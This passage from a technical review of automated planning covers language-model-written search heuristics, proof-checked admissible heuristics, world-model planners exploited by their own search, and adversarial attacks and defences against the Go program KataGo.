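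In figures that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the generated heuristics solved 70 of 90 tasks in Spanner, compared with 30 for a standard heuristic, but only 4 in Floortile, compared with the standard heuristic's 12. Each generated heuristic works only in the domain it was written for. In 2026, Gestrin and Seipp had a language model repeatedly revise heuristics in C++ and produced the first generated heuristics that work on any planning task and outperform the best hand-designed ones.

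*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to hierarchical planning. A hierarchical planner starts with a large task, such as moving a crate onto a stack, and replaces it with smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. One standard heuristic assumes that each task will be broken down in the way that takes the least work. In several domains, that is the breakdown for a task that is already done, so the heuristic misses most of the remaining work. For a crate-stacking domain, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a heuristic that instead adds four actions to its estimate for every crate in the way.

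The generated heuristics solved 143 of 180 problems with one language model and one search algorithm fixed in advance for each domain. Two standard heuristics solved 132 and 130 in the same planner. The comparison is not entirely even, because the generated heuristics could use the best of the chosen model's programs on each problem, while the standard heuristics could use the best of three search algorithms. Choosing the language model after seeing the results raised the generated heuristics' total to 155, about the same as the 153 solved by PANDA, the leading hierarchical planner.

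Of the 928 generated programs, only 482 solved any problem. The others failed mostly because they misused the planner's programming interface. A trial on one small problem removes most of the failing programs. A heuristic that runs but gives bad estimates can only slow the search, because this planner never discards a state because of its estimate.

### Programs that act without search

Chen and colleagues' action-picking programs are policies, so they have no queue of alternatives to return to. The researchers compared generated policies with generated heuristics and with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on 900 tasks, 90 from each of ten domains.

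| Method | Tasks solved | Domains solved completely | Fewest solved in a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, no search | 563 | 6 | 0 |
| Heuristic with search | 397 | 0 | 2 |
| LAMA | 557 | 1 | 11 |
| Policy or search, chosen on training tasks | 630 | 6 | 2 |

The policies did best in domains where a fixed routine always works, such as Blocksworld with a large table. In those domains, search spends time evaluating states it doesn't need. But the policies solved no tasks in Floortile or in Sokoban, which has dead ends. Search with a generated heuristic solved 32 of the Sokoban tasks.

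A policy can also help a search without replacing it. Giving the search a second queue for the states the policy recommended raised the total from 397 to 424. The combination in the last row of the table is simpler and more effective. For each domain, it tests both methods on small training tasks and uses whichever does better.

The policies sometimes produced very long plans. In Transport, some were up to 100 times as long as LAMA's, partly because the policy picked random actions that undid earlier ones. Most of the comparison concerns satisficing planning, where plan length doesn't count against them.

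### Proving that an estimate is never too high

Greedy best-first search can also return needlessly long plans, because it ignores how many actions it has already used. A* search instead expands the state with the lowest sum of actions so far and estimated actions remaining. It finds a shortest plan if the heuristic function is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the distance to the goal. Testing can't establish that a heuristic is admissible, since a single overestimate on some larger task could make A* miss the shortest plan.

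Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a proof that it is admissible, and the Lean proof checker verified the proof. One of the domains is Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers between floors. The heuristic is

*h* = 2*W* + *R* + *F*,

where *W* is the number of passengers waiting, *R* is the number in the lift, and *F* is the number of floors it still has to visit, apart from the one it is on. A waiting passenger must get in and out, which takes two actions, while a passenger in the lift only has to get out.

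Suppose the lift is on the ground floor, one passenger wants to go from floor 1 to floor 2, and another from floor 2 to floor 1. Then *h* = 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan has seven actions because the lift must visit one floor twice. The formula ignores the second visit, so it underestimates the number of actions, which is the safe kind of error.

The proof uses the facts that *h* is 0 whenever the goal is met and that no action lowers *h* by more than 1. A plan with *n* actions must bring *h* down to 0, so *h* can't have been greater than *n* at the start. This holds for any number of passengers and floors.

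With a limit of five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 tasks in 13 domains. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 272. One domain, Spanner, accounts for 42 of LeanPlan's 76 extra tasks, and Scorpion did better in five others. Three of the domains were new, so the language model could not have learned their solutions from public text. In those domains, LeanPlan solved 67 tasks and Scorpion solved 51.

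Writing and proving a heuristic took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain. Each proof depends on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no block has two others directly on top of it. The planner checks these assumptions before it starts and rejects any task that violates them, which happened three times in the tests.

### When the rules are learned too

In all these systems, exact rules determine what each action does. A robot working from camera images usually has no such rules, so it may plan with a world model, a network that has learned to predict the results of actions. The search can then return a plan that works only in the network's predictions.

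Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this with the cross-entropy method, a common way to plan with world models. In each iteration, the planner samples 300 action sequences and predicts where each will lead. It keeps the 30 whose predicted result is closest to the goal and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to them. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every iteration to see whether it worked.

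In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door in a wall between two rooms. Its plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after the standard 30, and 28% after 60, even though the model's predicted distance from the goal kept falling. Success fell much less on two other tasks, from a peak of 68% to 64% when a robot arm had to move a cube, and from 80% to 77% on another navigation task.

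More search can do harm because a low predicted cost may mean either that a plan is good or that the model has underestimated its cost. Suppose one plan has a true cost of 2 and a predicted cost of 2, while another has a true cost of 10 but a predicted cost of 1. A short search may find only the first and return it. A longer search also finds the second and returns that worse plan because its predicted cost is lower. As with long planning horizons, extra computation helps only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

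Tian and colleagues measured how often a planner solves a problem at some iteration but ends with a plan that fails. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planning method, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the planner had solved at some iteration. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The decline on Wall came largely from an error in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far an action would move the agent. As a result, the planner chose actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded in 82% of problems, and the share of lost solutions fell from 52% to 5%. Wall is therefore an extreme case, although planners also lost solutions on other tasks.

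The model's predictions barely helped detect the bad plans. On Wall, predicted cost distinguished plans that still worked from plans that no longer did about as well as chance. This is unsurprising, since the planner had selected both kinds for their low predicted cost.

Tian and colleagues proposed a "round-trip check" that asks whether the predicted states match the planned actions. The world models predict one state for every five actions. A small additional network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. If the plan contains much larger movements than the predicted states imply, the two sums disagree. The planner then minimises

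predicted cost + λ × mismatch,

where λ sets the weight of the check. The check compares sums because many different sequences of five actions lead from one state to the same next state, so the individual actions can't be recovered.

| Task | Best iteration, no check | 30 iterations, no check | 30 iterations, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 76% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 79% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 81% |

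Simply stopping early would therefore not have been enough on Wall or Cube. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time, but it did not significantly improve planners that seldom lost solutions, and the success rate of one of them fell from 67% to 52%. Researchers have to run plans in a simulator or the real world to find out which planners need the check.

Letting the agent plan again after acting also reduces the problem. On Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after ten iterations and then replans, success was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

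### How superhuman Go programs lose

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, searches with the exact rules of the game. But Go has too many possible continuations to search to the end, so KataGo uses a neural network to judge the positions where its search stops. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

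The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Its winning strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then capture the whole ring before KataGo defended it. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, so it was exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Human experts learned to use the same strategy, which also worked against other superhuman programs.

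Training against KataGo found its weakness automatically, so the experimenters, unlike the designers of the misleading puzzles, did not have to guess which shortcut it was using. Kim Sterelny worried that an intelligent opponent can learn to exploit simple rules, and that worry applies here to a network inside a powerful search.

KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. One output of the network, the policy, suggests which moves to explore. Another, the value, estimates the chance of winning from each new position. The search averages these values to judge the moves that led there. In simplified form, the error in an average of *n* values is about

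*b* ± σ/√*n*,

where *b* is the error that all the values share and σ is the typical size of their independent errors. More search reduces the second part but not the first. If the network wrongly judges the ring to be safe in every position the search examines, averaging thousands of them gives the same wrong answer. The exact rules correct the mistake only if the search reaches the capture itself, and the policy may direct it elsewhere.

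More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The adversary's win rate fell from about 97% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move to 72% when it examined 10 million, roughly 2,400 times as many. An amateur can learn to defend against the attack without that much search.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one, adding positions from the known attack to the program's training games. Another alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. Each defence worked well against the attacks used in its training, but new adversaries beat it.

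| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by KataGo | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The program had trained with this rule and its network received a list of the forbidden moves, but having the exact rules didn't keep the program from misjudging their consequences.

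The ring attacks that beat the nine-round defence differed from earlier ones in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's network had learned to defend against particular versions of the attack and did not generalise well to others.

For their remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which is designed for image-like data, with a vision transformer. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks, so the type of network wasn't the cause. They think the likely cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself. A copy with the same blind spot is unlikely to use ring attacks, so the network seldom gets the examples it needs. As with the graphs used to train small transformers to search, the training problems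 have to include the cases that defeat the shortcut.

### What each guarantee requires

| Guarantee | Rules and goal test | Estimate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every returned plan is correct | Exact | Any | Checking each action and the goal |
| The search finds a plan if one exists | Exact, with finitely many states | Any, if it never wrongly discards a state | Possibly examining every reachable state |
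| The plan is as short as possible | Exact | Never too high | A proof for each domain, and a longer search |
| A search that stops early chooses the best move | Exact | Accurate enough to rank the moves correctly wherever the search stops | Training on rare positions, with no assurance that it covers them all |

Requiring a shortest plan can greatly reduce the number of tasks a planner solves. On the 900 competition tasks that both groups used, LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281 with five minutes per task, while LAMA found plans of any length for 557 with 30 minutes. LAMA's longer time limit exaggerates the gap, but even Scorpion found shortest plans for only 221.

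Exactness is also relative to the description the planner receives. If a PDDL file leaves out the limit on the table's size, a planner can return a plan that has a verified proof of being the shortest but fails on a real table with room for only three stacks. A proof of admissibility also doesn't establish every other property of the search. For example, LeanPlan's proofs cover the plans it returns, but they don't certify that a task is unsolvable when it finds no plan.
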